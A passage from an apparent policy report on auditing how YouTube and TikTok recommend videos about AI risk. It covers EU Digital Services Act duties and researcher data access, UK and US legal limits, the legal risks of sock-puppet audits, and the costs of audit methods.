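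An audit should also separate criticism of the platform's owner from criticism of its rivals. Suppose accounts interested in AI get 2 videos criticizing Google for every 10 criticizing OpenAI on YouTube, but 4 for every 10 on TikTok. Relative to criticism of OpenAI, YouTube would show half as much criticism of Google as TikTok does. That would be suspicious but not conclusive, because Google's critics might simply post more on TikTok. Comparing only videos that creators uploaded to both services would partly address this. Even then, investigators couldn't tell from sock-puppet accounts whether the gap came from deliberate demotion or from a difference in audiences. They would need the company's ranking rules and internal messages.

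### What European law requires

The DSA's strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million users in the EU, including YouTube and TikTok. Article 34 requires these services to assess "systemic risks", including effects on civic discourse, fundamental rights, minors and mental well-being. They must also consider how their recommenders contribute to those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

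Neither article mentions beliefs about AI, and the subject has not been prominent in this year's assessments. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the AI risks in those assessments, which come from the use of AI and include self-harm involving chatbots, fake intimate images and fake product reviews. Freedom of expression is one of the fundamental rights in Article 34, so a platform could create a systemic risk by burying warnings about AI, just as it might by flooding people with them.

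The closest precedent is the Commission's case against TikTok. On November 6, 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that the For You feed breaches the DSA by drawing people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation and body image. Martin reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (2026) that investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, and argued that the harm came from repetition. They also concluded that TikTok's "Not interested" button stops working after a while. TikTok, which can still contest the findings, called them "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

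If the case succeeds, it will be easier to argue that a feed full of lawful AI-risk videos can also breach the DSA. But someone would have to show that the repetition harms viewers' well-being, not just that it changes their opinions about AI.

The Commission wants TikTok to recommend videos according to what people explicitly say they want, rather than signals like how long they watch. The proposed KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September 2026, would ban platforms from relying on engagement alone when they recommend content to children. Both measures could reduce an advantage that alarming videos get from holding attention. Neither requires regulators to decide how much exposure is right or whether AI will kill everyone.

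But enforcement is slow. This was the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok under the DSA, and *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, 2026) notes that the company has yet to face far-reaching consequences.

The DSA also gives auditors a possible baseline, because the largest platforms must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't profile the user. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, adopted in September 2026, platforms shouldn't nudge people toward the profiled version, or keep profiling them while the other one is active. An auditor could compare the two feeds on the same account. The feed without profiling still isn't neutral, since the platform has to rank videos by something, such as popularity.

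### Researchers' access to data in Europe and Britain

Article 40 of the DSA offers researchers two routes to platform data. Under paragraph 12, those who meet certain conditions can get data that is already public on the service. Under paragraph 4, "vetted" researchers can apply for internal data through a national regulator. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and publish their results free of charge. According to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, they can get only the data that is necessary and proportionate for studying systemic risks.

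The second route opened on October 29, 2025, when a delegated act (a detailed regulation that the Commission adopts under a law) came into force. Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reported that researchers can now ask for data about how platforms' systems work, including recommendations and algorithms. For an audit of AI-risk videos, the most useful data would be how often YouTube recommended each video, to how many people, and in which part of the site or app.

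By May 19, 2026, nearly seven months after the route opened, researchers had submitted only 49 applications, and regulators were still assessing them (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Most requested social media data to study risks such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes legal, technical and organizational barriers to this kind of research.

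An application about AI-risk videos would have the added difficulty of naming a systemic risk in the EU, and evidence about Americans alone wouldn't qualify. Tech Policy Press notes that scholars are still trying to define "systemic risk". The claim that YouTube keeps recommending distressing videos to people who reject them would be a better candidate than the claim that YouTube makes people believe in AI catastrophe, since that belief may be correct.

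The Commission has been firmer about public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers, partly through terms of service that barred them from collecting public data themselves. AliExpress avoided a fine by making commitments. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta over researchers' access to public data. Meta's binding commitments of November 30, 2026 cover a different part of that case, the reporting of illegal content and the handling of complaints.

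Britain has no equivalent of Article 40 in operation. Its Online Safety Act deals mainly with illegal content and material harmful to children, so it gives the regulator, Ofcom, little reason to investigate how YouTube affects adults' beliefs about AI. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create a right of access for researchers by regulation, but in September 2026 a taskforce was still recommending how to set up that access. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) says the taskforce found that researchers face significant barriers. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) attributes part of the problem to Twitter ending free access for academics in 2023 and Meta closing its CrowdTangle service a year later.

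### What American law allows

In the United States, an audit is unlikely to lead to a law that limits AI-risk videos. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. The court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority wrote that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show and how to order them. It added that a state can't override those choices to get a balance of views it prefers. Under that reasoning, a law that made YouTube recommend either fewer or more warnings about AI would probably be unconstitutional.

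The majority did not decide whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behavior, without applying any standards of the platform's own. YouTube's recommender predicts what people will watch, but it also demotes borderline videos and promotes trusted news sources. Rules that ignore the subject of a video seem more likely to survive a court challenge. In September 2025 a federal appeals court largely refused to block a California law that restricts personalized feeds for minors.

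An American version of Article 34 would also be vulnerable to legal challenge. In 2024 the same appeals court ruled against California's requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Officials can still publish their own information about AI risk and criticize YouTube's choices, as long as they don't threaten to punish the company.

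Researchers who run sock puppets usually break a platform's terms of service, which ban fake accounts or unauthorized automated access. This is probably not a crime. The main worry used to be the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. In 2020 a federal judge concluded that researchers who created fake accounts on job sites to test for discrimination wouldn't violate it. The Supreme Court read the law narrowly in another case a year later, and since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting people merely for breaking terms of service.

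Platforms can also sue auditors for breach of contract or close their accounts. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical research about it, and a judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X was trying to punish speech. Winning such a case still costs money, so a university will want its lawyers to approve an audit before it starts. In Europe, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act offers some protection for collecting public data, but it less clearly covers the use of fake accounts.

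### Sock puppets, internal data and randomized tests

Policymakers who want to know more about AI-risk recommendations could support a sock-puppet audit, seek internal data, or arrange a randomized test of real feeds. The three would settle different questions:

| Question | Sock-puppet audit | Internal data | Randomized feed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does watching AI-risk videos bring more of them? | Yes | Yes | Only if it varies what people watch |
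| How many real people get many of them? | No | Yes | Only among participants |
| Did a company deliberately demote criticism? | No | Possibly, with internal documents | No |
| Do recommendations change beliefs? | No | No | Yes |
| How much exposure is right? | No | No | No |

The sock-puppet audit is the cheapest option and the only one that needs nobody's permission, though it carries the legal risks above. It could be finished within a year. Staff time would probably cost much more than the $10,000 a month for accounts.

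Platforms already keep internal data, but getting access to it can take years. The Commission spent two and a half years developing its investigative methods for the TikTok case. It obtained internal documents and had psychologists and psychiatrists help analyze about 20,000 videos. One official said the team "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is encouraging for researchers, because records of what people saw are easier to request and interpret than a recommender's code.

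A **randomized test** is expensive for outsiders because the likely effect is small. Suppose half the participants get their normal recommendations and the other half get a feed without AI-risk videos, and that this changes the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points, the starting estimate from earlier. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, each group would need:

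participants = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 0.4² ≈ 61,000

At $20 per person, the two groups would cost about $2.4 million. It would be much cheaper to add enough AI-risk videos to people's recommendations to move the average by 4 points, because the experiment would then need only about 610 people per group. However, it would measure the effect of the added videos rather than that of YouTube's current recommendations.

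A platform could run the full-size test far more easily, and at least one has withheld a safety feature from an apparently random group of users for comparison. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, of a control group. About 10% of users were in this group and didn't get changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of them was a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. US senators have demanded answers from the company. A test of AI-risk recommendations should recruit consenting adults and leave every existing safeguard on.
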